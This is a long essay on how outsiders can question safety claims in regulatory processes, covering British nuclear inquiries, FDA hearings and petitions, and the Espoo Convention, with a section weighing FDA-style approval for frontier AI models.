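According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1986), running the Sizewell B inquiry had cost the Department of Energy about £890,000 by the end of March 1986, and the CEGB had agreed to cover about £2,299,000 more, for a total of about £3.2 million. A later answer in Hansard (2002) gave £2.5 million for the same items. The 1986 figure is probably more accurate, because it is itemised and dates from the time, and the costs can't have fallen since. Neither figure includes what the parties spent on their own cases. *Sizewell B* (O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue, 1988) puts the total including that spending at £25 million at least.

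Objectors paid for their own experts and lawyers. At a preliminary meeting in June 1982, counsel for Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the public would not see the inquiry as fair unless the government funded the objectors. Layfield set out the objectors' arguments in a letter to Lawson, who refused to provide funding. Lawson later told MPs that a committee of electricity workers' unions also strongly opposed public funding (Hansard, *Pressurised Water Reactor Sizewell*). A Conservative MP whose constituency was next to the site had suggested that the CEGB could pay through a board of trustees. Lawson said that was up to the CEGB.

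### Testing the complaints

Critics of the inquiry complained most about its length. Just over six years passed between application and consent, but the hearings took only 26 months. They opened nearly two years after the application, and after they closed Layfield spent 21 months writing most of his report. The questioning accounted for some of that writing time, since it helped to produce a record that included some 5,000 documents.

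The delay also left the record out of date. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, after the hearings had closed. Orme pointed out that the report's 3,000 pages did not mention it, and he wanted the government to reopen the inquiry. David Howell, a former Conservative Energy Secretary, replied that the Soviet reactor was of a completely different type and had no bearing on Sizewell. That was a question for expert witnesses, but no one could put it to them because the hearings were over.

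The complaint about unequal resources is also well founded. Kay describes a glaring gap in knowledge between the two sides, and says one CEGB witness spoke of "closed expertise", meaning subjects on which only the CEGB was competent to speak. He concludes that the objectors had nothing useful to say about the business case and preferred general protest. He believes the inquiry reached the wrong answer on the economics because the CEGB had built its model on unrealistic assumptions. He thinks only an inspector with the power and money to investigate for himself could have found this out. Friends of the Earth could answer that the objectors had no rival model because nobody would pay for one.

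The record doesn't quite fit either view. Layfield found that the CEGB had "significantly over-estimated" future oil and coal prices, so the inquiry exposed some bad assumptions. He had also done some of what Kay recommends by hiring his own analysts, whose work helped persuade him that nuclear power would be cheaper than coal. By the time MPs debated the report, fuel prices had fallen and the same analysts had concluded that this prediction was no longer reliable. Hiring independent analysts therefore did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

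The best argument for the inquiry is that it exposed gaps in the safety submission. Layfield found that human error could greatly affect safety and that no reliable methods existed for quantifying it. An accident probability that leaves out operators' mistakes, or relies on guesses about them, is a weak basis for calling a reactor safe. He wanted a training simulator ready for use at least a year before fuel went into the reactor. He also asked the inspectorate to satisfy itself about a possible electrical fault involving the station's two generators.

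Layfield's most lasting point was that the government should consent only if it confidently expected the risk to be tolerable, and that the tolerable level should reflect the public's views as far as practicable. Britain then had no published standard of this kind for nuclear power stations. The Health and Safety Executive, the inspectorate's parent body, published one in 1988 and gave evidence on it at the Hinkley Point inquiry (Hansard, 1989). By December 1987 the inspectorate had also written two of Layfield's 13 recommendations into the site licence (Hansard, written answer, 1987).

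It is harder to establish how much of this the objectors achieved, because Layfield's assessors and the inspectorate were examining the same material. O'Riordan and colleagues think nobody will ever know how far the inquiry led to a safer or cheaper reactor, and they call the final decision inevitable. Layfield treated the missing methods for human error as a subject for more research and recommended consent anyway. The questioning changed the conditions on which the CEGB built the plant, but probably never came close to stopping it.

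### The Planning Act 2008

The *Planning Act 2008* replaced inquiries of this kind for nationally significant infrastructure, including large power stations. An inspector or panel, called the examining authority, now has six months to examine the application, mainly in writing. A minister still makes the decision. A member of the public only has to register a view in time to become an "interested party".

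An interested party can always put its case in writing and may also speak. The examining authority must hold a hearing on a specific issue if it needs one to examine the issue adequately or to give an interested party a fair chance to put its case. But section 94 lets the authority decide whether anyone may question a speaker, and for how long. The authority must start from the principle that it asks the questions itself, and can depart from this only if someone else's questioning is necessary to ensure "adequate testing of any representations" or to give a person a fair chance to put their case.

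This resembles the NRC's practice of leaving questions to the judges, but the second exception is more generous to objectors, because a British examining authority must consider whether the process is fair to them even if it has heard all it needs. However, the authority makes this decision itself, and an afternoon of cross-examination leaves it less time to meet its deadline.

The authority may also refuse to hear representations that are irrelevant, vexatious, frivolous or repetitive, or that challenge the merits of a national policy statement. These statements set out government policy on a type of infrastructure, including whether the country needs more of it. The rule excludes the kind of argument over need and economics that took up much of the Sizewell B inquiry. This saves months, but nobody can use the hearing to ask whether the benefits justify the risk, which was a condition of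 Layfield's recommendation.

Sizewell C, a larger station planned next to Sizewell B, shows how the system works in a difficult case. The examining authority held about a week of open hearings and 15 hearings on specific issues, according to *Planning Inspectorate completes its work on Sizewell C*, by the parish council of Walberswick, a village near the site. The authority received 4,204 documents, compared with 1,182 for the present Hinkley Point C project. Layfield received about 5,000 and had more than four times as long to hear about them.

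Even so, the five examiners found a serious gap without any cross-examination by objectors. The developer had not secured a permanent supply of drinking-quality water, which the station would need throughout its life, and the examiners concluded that the case for consent had not been made. The Energy Secretary was free to decide that the water supply could be settled later, and he gave consent in July 2022. The campaign group Together Against Sizewell C challenged his handling of the water supply in court, but the High Court (2023) rejected its claim.

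### Where the safety case is judged

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), not the planning examination, decides whether a reactor is safe. ONR took over from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate and licenses sites under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Under national planning policy, examiners should assume that the licensing regime will work properly, so they will normally reply that a question about the reactor's cooling system is a matter for ONR. ONR's specialists read the developer's safety case and question the developer in private, without a public hearing. ONR publishes many of its assessment reports, but outsiders generally see them after the questioning is over.

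The Sizewell C developer applied for its licence in June 2020, and ONR granted it in May 2024. ONR's *Internal hazards proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* covers dangers that start inside the plant, such as fires and flooding. It recommended granting the licence although the developer still had to develop that part of the safety case further. ONR relied on later hold points, which are stages the developer may not pass without ONR's permission. This is a sensible way to regulate a project that takes a decade to design and build, but it means that ONR does not approve a complete safety case at any single point. A right to question the developer "before approval" would therefore need to specify which approval.

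Outsiders can challenge an ONR licence through judicial review, but the court mostly considers whether the regulator acted lawfully and doesn't reassess the engineering. In a freedom of information request published by ONR (2026), the requester asked what the regulator had spent on such a case, which they said a local group had brought over Sizewell C.

The split between the two processes creates a further problem, which objectors say Sizewell C illustrates. Together Against Sizewell C (TASC) says in a funding appeal that documents published by ONR revealed plans for flood barriers that the planning examination had never assessed. It argues that the examination should have covered them, because nobody can raise the platform under the station once it is built. The Energy Secretary refused to vary or revoke the consent, and in December 2025 the High Court refused permission to challenge that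 decision (Francis Taylor Building, *Judicial Review Challenge to Refusal To Revoke Sizewell C DCO Dismissed*, 2025). Whatever the merits of TASC's claim, if one authority judges safety and another judges environmental effects on a different timetable, a safety measure can appear after the only public examination of its side effects has closed.

The case for leaving safety to the Office for Nuclear Regulation is that its specialists have full access, including to security-sensitive material that could not be discussed in an open hearing. But outsiders have to trust that the specialists asked the hard questions. At Sizewell B, objectors could question the inspectorate's witnesses about what they had asked.

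### Public comments on a reactor design

The public can raise technical points with a reactor's designer through the Generic Design Assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators examine a design before or alongside a licence application for a particular site. The company requesting the assessment, usually the reactor vendor, is called the requesting party.

The vendor publishes design documents on its website and updates them during the assessment. Members of the public send comments or questions, and the vendor answers them. The regulators can see these exchanges and use them in their assessment. The public can comment until about four months before the regulators issue a formal statement or decision, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025). For the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, the comment process opened in November 2017 and ran until the last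 months of an assessment that finished in early 2022. The Environment Agency also consults the public separately on its preliminary findings.

A retired engineer who thinks the vendor has underestimated how fast a valve wears out can point to the relevant page and ask for the test data, without needing legal standing or a lawyer. He can also raise the problem while the vendor can still change the valve cheaply, whereas objectors at a planning inquiry usually face a design that is largely settled.

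The engineer's position is much weaker if the answer is poor. ONR's *Get involved* says that the regulators encourage companies to publish design information, which is less than requiring it. ONR's *GDA comments process* describes the comment procedures as agreed between the regulators and the requesting party, so the commenter is not a party to them. No presiding officer rules on whether a reply is adequate, and the vendor can withhold sensitive nuclear information and commercial secrets. The engineer can complain to ONR, but it may not pursue the point. The process is close in form to written questions, the third step on the ladder of involvement, but it gives him no entitlement that he could enforce.

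### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The government has since set out to speed up nuclear regulation. In November 2025, a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset" of a system it considered too complex, according to the UK government's *Taskforce calls for radical reset of nuclear regulation in UK* (2025). The government accepted the recommendations in principle and published its implementation plan in March 2026. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026) reports that the government expects to finish by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

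The first step is to name one lead regulator for each nuclear project. The taskforce also proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which Linklaters' *UK nuclear regulatory reform* says would follow by the end of 2027. A single body would be more likely to notice that a safety measure has environmental effects, which could help with the problem of the flood barriers. Public questioning could also be easier to organise, because there would be only one decision to question. But these measures change how officials divide the work, and don't in themselves give outsiders any right to an answer.

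The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 removes the legal duty on developers of major projects to consult the public before they apply. It also gives campaigners fewer chances to revive a court challenge that a judge has found to be wholly without merit. Ministers argued that compulsory consultation had made developers cautious and applications enormous. Without that duty, local people may first see a detailed proposal when the developer submits it, shortly before the six-month examination begins.

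## Objections and petitions at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines and food additives. Like the nuclear regulators, it has had to settle how far outsiders can challenge a company's evidence. In the 1960s it held a courtroom-style hearing on peanut butter, which critics of such hearings still cite. In 1980 it asked three independent scientists to judge a dispute over the sweetener aspartame. It also takes written petitions from anyone, and drug makers have used these to delay cheaper competitors.

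### The peanut butter hearing

US law lets the FDA define what a food must contain to be sold under its common name. *When does it stop being peanut butter?* (Boyce, 2016) describes how the FDA found that Jif, which Procter & Gamble launched in 1958, was only 75 per cent peanuts, and concluded that the company had no right to call it peanut butter. The FDA proposed a minimum of 95 per cent peanuts in 1959 and soon lowered this to 90. The manufacturers' association wanted 87, and neither side would give way, so the FDA had to hold a hearing.

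The hearing resembled a trial, with expert witnesses, cross-examination and arguments over which evidence to admit. It ran from autumn 1965 to spring 1966. According to *Food Standard Innovations*, an official FDA history, it took 20 weeks and filled nearly 8,000 pages of transcript. The FDA kept its 90 per cent standard for peanut butter, and a federal appeals court upheld the figure in 1970, 11 years after the first proposal.

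The case gave an example to people who already thought that agencies behaved too much like courts. Boyer (1972) described a wave of such criticism in *Alternatives to Administrative Trial-Type Hearings*, along with examples suggesting that trial-type proceedings "may collapse under their own weight". In 1979 President Carter complained at a press conference that the FDA should not have needed 12 years and a record of over 100,000 pages to decide how many peanuts belong in peanut butter.

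This is only partly fair as an argument against letting outsiders question safety claims. The hearing took up less than a twentieth of the 11 years. The FDA spent six years on proposals and comments before the hearing, and the decision and the lawsuit took the remaining four, though a shorter transcript would presumably have made both quicker. The testimony was also less than a tenth of the length Carter gave, though that figure may have included exhibits and other papers.

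An FDA official said that the agency wasn't necessarily calling a peanut butter with fewer peanuts a bad product, only one that shoppers did not expect under that name. Cross-examination can bring out a test result that a company left out of its report, but it is much less useful for deciding how few peanuts a product can contain and still be called peanut butter.

Most of the trouble came from the main opponents, the makers of Skippy, Jif and Peter Pan, rather than from ordinary objectors. These companies had money for lawyers and a commercial interest in the result. A 1954 change in the law had allowed any interested person to start the process of setting a food standard. According to an FDA history, this created "an open forum for trade wars".

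The best-known outsider was Ruth Desmond, co-founder of the Federation of Homemakers, a consumer group, who cross-examined witnesses without a lawyer. When Procter & Gamble's lawyer suggested separating the technical and consumer parts of the hearing, Desmond objected, and the hearing examiner assured her she could attend all of it. She asked one manufacturer whether the long delay was getting customers used to peanut butter with fewer peanuts, which the examiner called a significant question. According to Boyce, she held out for 95 per cent peanuts in the hope of getting 90.

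The remaining criticism is that nobody could stop well-funded parties from arguing at length over very little. A limit on hearing time would have helped, but a test like the NRC's for contentions would not have, because the dispute was real and bore directly on the decision.

### The aspartame board

The FDA approved aspartame in July 1974 for uses such as table sweeteners, breakfast cereal and chewing gum. The law on food additives lets people object after an approval and ask for a formal hearing, and two parties did. John Olney, a psychiatrist at Washington University in St Louis, had studied how amino acids, including one of the two in aspartame, can harm animals' brains. James Turner, a lawyer, objected for himself and for a consumer group called LABEL. Both were mainly worried about brain damage in children.

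The objectors to aspartame gave up their right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a public board of inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists. The agency had never used such a board. The manufacturer, G. D. Searle, agreed not to sell aspartame in the meantime. The FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981) gives the history.

The board did not hear evidence until 1980. Much of the delay came from the FDA's own doubts, not the objectors' questions. In 1975 early results from an audit of Searle's animal research cast doubt on the company's records, and the FDA suspended the approval. University pathologists and FDA staff then spent more than two years checking 15 key aspartame studies and concluded that they were authentic.

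Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods each nominated scientists for the board. The acting commissioner chose a brain scientist and a nutritional biochemist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a pathologist from the University of California. Olney also asked the board to consider whether aspartame might cause brain tumours. The bureau thought his concern was mistaken, but the commissioner at the time added the question.

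The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a board's proceedings as "a scientific inquiry rather than a legal trial". Participants submit their material before the first hearing and present their views in person. The aspartame board heard three days of testimony, mostly from Olney, Searle and the bureau, and had two consultants of its own. After the parties filed written arguments, the board examined the studies much as a journal's reviewers would, asking, for example, whether Searle's rats had more brain tumours than rats of that strain normally do.

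In October 1980 the board rejected the original objection. The commissioner later explained that an adult would need to take about 600 aspartame tablets at one sitting to reach even the lower danger level set for pregnant women. But the board agreed with Olney that the rat studies did not rule out brain tumours. It withdrew the approval until Searle or someone else had done more animal tests.

Arthur Hull Hayes, the new FDA commissioner, overruled the board on tumours in July 1981. The main dispute was over how often untreated rats develop tumours. The board had relied on published studies with rates below 1 per cent, which made the rate in Searle's rats look suspiciously high. Hayes thought those studies were flawed and had probably missed tumours. He gave more weight to data from the National Cancer Institute, which had found a rate of 2.2 per cent in 368 untreated rats of the strain Searle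 had used, from the same supplier and at the same laboratory. Searle's own untreated rats had a rate of about 2 per cent.

If 2 per cent was normal, the sensible test was to compare treated and untreated rats within each study. Everyone agreed that one of the two main studies showed no effect by that test. In the other, the board had seen signs that tumours became more common with higher doses and appeared sooner. Hayes replied that the dose trend depended largely on a single unusual tumour, and the evidence of earlier tumours partly on factual errors. He also cited a new Japanese study that had found no sign of brain tumours.

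Hayes's argument about the rats is strong, but the way he reached the decision is open to criticism. The Japanese study arrived after the board had finished, and he acknowledged that the hearing's participants had not critiqued it. His decision therefore relied partly on evidence the objectors had not tested, even though they had won the right to do so.

The FDA's legal standard was also demanding. Searle had to show a "reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists" that the additive was harmless. UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on a six-member FDA team reviewing the case did not think Searle had met the standard, and one had called the tumour data "worrisome". Including the board, at least six qualified people were not convinced. Hayes could answer that the standard doesn't require unanimity, and he could point to mistakes the board had made.

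In 1987 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, largely backed the FDA in its report *FDA's Approval of Aspartame*. The office found that Hayes's decision had addressed the scientific issues the board raised, and it found no evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve the sweetener.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, later considered whether boards were worth keeping. Supporters told it that scientists should be free to work as they normally do, while critics said the advice cost too much. ACUS favoured more experiments, noting that a study it had commissioned attributed much of the cost and delay of the only two boards to management problems that the FDA could fix. The rules were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of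 Inquiry* (1979).

### Petitions from rival drug makers

A citizen petition is a written request for the FDA to take an action or refrain from one. Petitioners don't need a lawyer, and many petitions raise concerns about safety. But a company could also use a petition to protect a profitable drug. When another firm applied to sell a generic copy, the original maker could petition the FDA to demand more tests. If the agency delayed approval while it considered the request, the original maker kept the market to itself for longer, even if the petition eventually failed.

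Congress responded in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It covers petitions about pending applications for generics and certain other drugs that rely on earlier approvals. The FDA may delay an approval because of such a petition only if it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. It must then tell the applicant within 30 days which issues justify the delay.

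The section also requires petitioners to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they have included the unfavourable information they know of. They must say when they first learned the facts behind the petition and who is paying them to file it. These disclosures make it harder for a company to hold back an objection until shortly before a rival's approval, or to conceal its role by having a consultant file the petition.

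Originally the FDA had 180 days to answer. RAPS (2016) reports that a 2012 law cut this to 150 days and extended the section to biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines. The FDA can deny a petition at any point if the petition's main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. Because both conditions must hold, the FDA still has to answer a petition that raises a valid issue, even if a rival filed it mainly to cause delay.

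Companies looked for ways around the new rules. Pink Sheet's *Citizen Petitions* (2011) describes the FDA's worries about firms that filed one petition after another or asked the agency to reconsider past decisions. Some of the petitions came from companies that had not developed the original drug.

The best figures are in FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, which covers petitions resolved between fiscal years 2008 and 2023. As of July 2026, it was the latest report listed on FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page.

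| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 189 | 71% |
| Granted in part | 58 | 22% |
| Granted | 10 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 3% |
| Total | 265 | 100% |

Only 4 per cent of petitioners got everything they asked for, but about a quarter got at least something, so the petitions may have been more useful than the first figure suggests. Some of the partial successes may have been trivial. Others may have come from companies that wanted delay but had also noticed a real problem, since the original maker often knows a drug better than anyone else.

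Because of the deadline, the FDA has to answer these petitions ahead of its other work, which includes petitions from people with serious safety concerns and no product to protect. BioCentury's *FDA blasts ANDA Citizen's Petitions* (2013) quotes the agency's complaint that the petitions often raise no valid scientific issue. Congress wrote the rule to stop companies from abusing the process, but the rule also gave these companies' petitions priority.

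The number of petitions has since fallen. The FDA received 25 such petitions in the 2017 fiscal year, according to FDAnews' *FDA Says 505(q) Petitions Pull Resources From Safety Activities* (2019), and four in 2023. No petition delayed an approval in 2023. The agency thinks its 2019 guidance may have helped. The guidance said the FDA would report to Congress any petition filed mainly to delay an approval, and refer it to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The FDA did not find that any petition in 2023 had this purpose. Companies may have stopped filing petitions for delay, or the agency may find motive hard to prove.

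The most useful part of section 505(q) is probably the rule that a petition doesn't by itself delay a drug's approval. A company gains little from a weak objection if the FDA can approve the rival drug while it considers the petition. The disadvantage is that the FDA may also answer a good objection only after the drug is on sale. The applicant doesn't have to answer the petitioner at all, so a petition is more like a comment to the FDA than a question to the applicant.

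### Advisory committees

Outsiders can attend the same advisory committee meetings as the company. Advisory committees are panels of experts, mostly doctors and scientists from outside the FDA, whom the agency consults on difficult applications. A person with a right to a formal hearing may ask for a committee instead, under the rules in Lexaris' *Formal Evidentiary Public Hearing*.

The company and the FDA's reviewers present their evidence, and members of the public can speak during an open session, but only the committee's members ask questions. Suppose a patient's daughter suspects that a trial excluded people who dropped out with liver trouble. She can say so in her few minutes, and a liver specialist on the committee may raise it with the company. If no one does, the company need not respond. An NRC licensing board at least receives the parties' proposed questions, though it can ignore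 them.

A specialist on an FDA advisory committee will often question a drug company better than an outside objector could, and the company can't wear out a committee as it might an unpaid volunteer. But the committee's vote is only advice. The FDA decides when to consult a committee and what to ask it, and can approve a drug that the members voted against.

### Whether the drug model suits frontier AI

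Proposals to license AI models often refer to the FDA. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called for an FDA-like regime at a congressional hearing in 2023, and some later bills would also have required approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) give the fullest treatment of the comparison in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

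The case for the FDA's model is that it combines incentives for firms with powers the regulator keeps after approval. A firm that needs approval has a reason to test more, and to test in the way the regulator prefers. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust. Rules that only require disclosure don't give firms the same incentives. After approval, the regulator can still demand more studies or take the product off the market.

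Libertarian critics reply that self-regulation, legal duties of care and lawsuits could control the harms without licensing. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this may be right, but point out that many industries have both approval and liability, so an argument for one isn't an argument against the other. They are more concerned about whether frontier AI meets the conditions that make drug approval workable.

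Patients take the same drug molecule that the company tested, but a developer or its customers can retrain an AI model after approval or connect it to new software, and either can change what the model can do. The regulator would have to decide how much change makes a model a new product. Anyone who had questioned the developer about the old version would need to know whether the answers still held.

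Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely it is. Olney and Searle disagreed about aspartame, but both were counting brain tumours in rats. Experts often can't estimate how likely the harms they foresee from frontier AI are, and there may be harms they haven't foreseen. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that banks underwent before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. But they also warn against choosing the strictest rule because someone can imagine the end of the world.

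Timing is also a difficulty. An unapproved drug can be stored without hurting many people, but someone could steal an AI model before its developer applies to release it. This suggests requiring approval before a large training run, but at that point there are no test results for the regulator or anyone else to question.

Enforcement might be easier than it first appears. Training the most advanced models takes so much computing power that data-centre companies could notice unreported projects, and high costs may keep the number of developers small. Cheaper training methods would weaken both safeguards. Drug regulation also has gaps in compliance. Five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had met their commitments on only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies that the agency had required or agreed with them.

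Some of the conditions the FDA now relies on emerged after it was founded. Scientists developed better trials alongside the agency, and the law created the category of investigational drug, which lets officials see what companies are testing. Carpenter and Ezell therefore don't treat the poor fit between FDA-style approval and AI as permanent. They recommend first experimenting with other forms of regulation and improving the tests. They expected direct rules for AI developers to become more common, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order and European law. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

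## Neighbouring states' rights under the Espoo Convention

British inquiries and American hearings mainly serve people inside the country that takes the decision. A reactor accident can also harm people across a border, and the authority that licenses the reactor may have no duty to listen to them. The Espoo Convention is meant to fill this gap by letting neighbouring states take part before a project is approved. Governments adopted it at Espoo, Finland, in February 1991, and it came into force in 1997. It has about 45 parties, mostly European states, and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) provides its secretariat.

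### From notification to decision

Under UNECE's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), the state where a project would take place is the "party of origin", and a state that the project is likely to harm is an "affected party". The treaty lists 22 types of activity, including nuclear reactors, oil refineries, large dams and large pulp mills. The treaty's duties apply when a listed project is likely to cause significant harm across a border. States can also agree to treat an unlisted project in the same way.

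The procedure then has six main steps:

1. The party of origin notifies any state that it thinks the project may affect. It must do this as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public.
2. The neighbour replies by the deadline in the notice. If it declines to take part or doesn't answer, it loses its rights to the later steps.
3. The party of origin sends the environmental impact assessment. This must describe reasonable alternatives where appropriate, including not building at all. It must also state the prediction methods, the assumptions behind them and the gaps in knowledge.
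4. People in the affected areas of the neighbouring state receive the documents and can send objections to the deciding authority. Their opportunity to take part must be equivalent to the one that the party of origin gives its own public.
5. The two governments consult each other about the possible harm and how to reduce it, within a period that they agree at the start.
6. The party of origin decides. It must take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the consultations, and send the neighbour its decision with the reasons.

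If either state learns something before construction starts that could have materially changed the decision, it must tell the other. They must then consult on whether to revise the decision if either asks.

Suppose a government plans a reactor near a border, and hydrologists in the next country think the flood forecast is too low. The assessment must state the assumptions behind the forecast, so the hydrologists can see what to challenge. They can submit their own figures, and their government can raise the subject in the consultations. This is more than a right to comment, because the party of origin must consult the neighbouring government. But no article obliges it to answer a particular question by a particular date. The nearest thing to a guaranteed answer is the statement of reasons, which comes with the decision, too late for a follow-up. The developer has no direct duties to the neighbour,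 because all the duties fall on governments.

The neighbouring state also has no veto. An authority that reads an objection, explains why it disagrees and approves the project has probably taken due account of it. Few governments would have signed a treaty that let a neighbour stop their power stations, and a neighbour with a veto could use it to extract concessions on unrelated matters. But without a veto, the usefulness of the neighbour's right depends on how willing the party of origin is to engage.

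The Convention also lets countries keep laws that protect industrial secrets and national security. It has no equivalent of the NRC's protective orders, so a neighbour's experts may never see what the party of origin withholds.

### The inquiry commission and the Bystroe Canal

The party of origin first judges whether significant harm is likely. If it decides that it isn't, it sends no notice, and the neighbour may learn of the project from news reports. Under Article 3(7), the neighbour can contest this decision by asking for enough information to discuss the question. If the two states still disagree, either can refer the question to an inquiry commission, unless they agree on another method.

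The commission has three members: a scientific or technical expert appointed by each state, and a president chosen by those two experts who has no connection with either country. A state cannot easily stall the process, because the head of the UNECE secretariat eventually appoints an expert if the state fails to, and the commission can finish its work even if one side does not take part. Both states must give the commission the relevant documents and help it call witnesses. It has two months to deliver an opinion, or up to four if it needs an extension, and the states normally split the cost.

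The commission is the only independent body in the procedure that rules on a disputed point. It advises only on whether harm is likely, which settles whether the neighbouring state should take part, but it doesn't decide whether the project should go ahead.

Romania used the procedure against Ukraine. In 2004 Ukraine began dredging the Bystroe branch of the Danube delta to open a shipping route to the Black Sea. It argued that the Convention did not apply because the work was on its own territory. This argument was weak, since the treaty concerns projects on one state's territory that harm another. According to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, the commission of Ukrainian, Romanian and independent experts unanimously found in 2006 that significant cross-border harm was likely. Dredging would destroy floodplain where fish spawn and birds nest, and the extra sediment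 would harm fish downstream.

The opinion did not stop the work. *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006), from the international commission that protects the Danube (ICPDR), reports that a dredger returned on 4 November, a few months after the opinion, to clear stretches that had silted up. ICPDR's *Finding a common ground for international cooperation* (2008) says Ukraine continued the project before it moved towards dialogue.

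The longer-term effect was larger. In November 2022, according to Environment People Law, a Ukrainian legal group, Romania and Ukraine signed an agreement on how to apply the Convention between them. It covers notification, access to documents, consultation and monitoring, and provides for a joint assessment commission. A year later, the Ukrainian Sea Ports Authority's *Report on the Public Discussion of the planned activity* (2023) recorded a public discussion of plans to reconstruct the route. The developers of the new assessment used the inquiry commission's conclusions to decide which cross-border effects mattered most. Romania therefore got something close to the procedure it had asked for, about 19 years after the dredging began. The independent finding probably helped, because Ukraine's own expert had signed it, so Ukraine could not dismiss it as Romanian propaganda.

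### Hinkley Point C

In 2013 the British government approved Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station on the Somerset coast, about 150 miles from Ireland. It had not notified Ireland under the Convention, because it did not think the station was likely to cause significant harm there.

An Taisce, the National Trust for Ireland, challenged the consent for the Hinkley nuclear plant in the English courts. Only a state can call for an inquiry commission, so the charity relied on the European Union directive that puts similar duties into EU law. The High Court rejected the claim in December 2013, according to the Irish Times' *An Taisce loses UK challenge over Hinkley nuclear plant* (2013). The Court of Appeal agreed in August 2014, holding that the minister did not have to consult Ireland if he was convinced that the plant was not likely to have significant effects there, according to WLR Daily's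 *Regina (An Taisce (The National Trust for Ireland)) v Secretary of State* (2014).

The case depended on the meaning of "likely", as Local Government Lawyer's *An Taisce loses Hinkley Point case at Court of Appeal* explains. A severe accident at a modern reactor is very improbable, but could spread radioactive material a long way. If "likely" refers to the chance of an accident, a well-designed reactor will almost never trigger the duty to notify, but if it refers to what would happen after an accident, most reactors near a border will.

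The Convention's Implementation Committee leaned towards the second reading. The Committee examines complaints about compliance and reports to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of member states. According to Energy Voice, it warned the British government of a "profound suspicion of non-compliance" for not notifying countries that fallout might reach, however unlikely an accident was. It later recommended that Britain hold discussions with possibly affected states, including those that could not exclude significant harm, to agree whether notification was still useful. An Phoblacht (2016), the newspaper of the Irish party Sinn Féin, quotes the recommendation.

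In June 2017 the compliance committee of a separate treaty, the Aarhus Convention on public participation in environmental decisions, also criticised Britain. It held that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be even if one is very unlikely, according to the Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. The British government replied that it had consulted widely before giving consent and was confident that the station would have no significant adverse effect on any other country.

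Britain's reading has some merit, because the treaty uses the word "likely" and a rule that counted every conceivable accident might require a government to consult much of Europe about each reactor. But the claim that an accident is improbable is a main conclusion of the reactor's safety case. Under the English courts' approach, a minister who accepts that conclusion can deny the neighbours any formal chance to question it. The same reasoning would deny every foreign government a formal chance to question the illustrative AI safety case of Buhl and colleagues, which also claims that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Sending a notice and documents is a small burden compared with that exclusion, and a neighbour can decline to take part.

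The Irish government did not press the point hard. The committee asked Ireland for its view in 2013. An Phoblacht reports that the campaign group Friends of the Irish Environment complained that the government's reply left out an important part of its own experts' work. The reply cited a report by the Radiological Protection Institute of Ireland but did not mention the effects it predicted in Ireland from a major release. When the Aarhus finding came out, the government told the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament, that Ireland was not a party to that case. A right that belongs to a government protects its people only if the government chooses to use it, and its other dealings with the neighbouring state may discourage it from doing so.

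The Meeting of the Parties considered Hinkley at Minsk in June 2017, along with the Ostrovets plant in Belarus and life extensions for old reactors in Ukraine. It ended without endorsing any decision, which EUobserver's *Nuclear accountability curbed by EU politics and industry interests* (2017) calls unprecedented. Bankwatch, a network of environmental groups that campaigns on these cases, blames the European Union. Bankwatch says the EU came under pressure from its nuclear member states and avoided findings that would set a precedent. This is one side's account, but the lack of a decision is not in dispute.

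In July 2017 the UK government (2017) wrote to Germany. It maintained that it had not breached the Convention, pointed out that the Meeting of the Parties had not endorsed the committee's recommendations, and invited comments on the environmental information. An annex to the letter, *Hinkley Point C Espoo Transboundary Consultation* (2017), consists largely of links and describes a non-technical summary as the most relevant document. Germany received the letter about four years after the British government had approved the station. The complaints led to this correspondence, but too late to influence the consent.

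### Ostrovets

Lithuania had a stronger case. The Ostrovets (or Astravyets) plant is in Belarus, about 45 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital and a city of half a million people. Lithuania objected mainly to the site. It wanted to know which other locations Belarus had considered, how it had compared them, and why it had chosen one so close to Vilnius.

Lithuania had a chance to comment on Belarus's nuclear plant, but its comments had little effect. NucNet's *Belarus nuclear plant in non compliance with Espoo Convention* summarises an April 2013 report, which found that Belarus had approved the site without holding formal consultations with Lithuania, giving its reasons or taking due account of Lithuania's comments. Russia and Belarus had already signed a construction contract in July 2012. In 2014, the Meeting of the Parties found Belarus in breach and asked it to consider Lithuania's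 concerns and approach the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for an independent assessment of the site.

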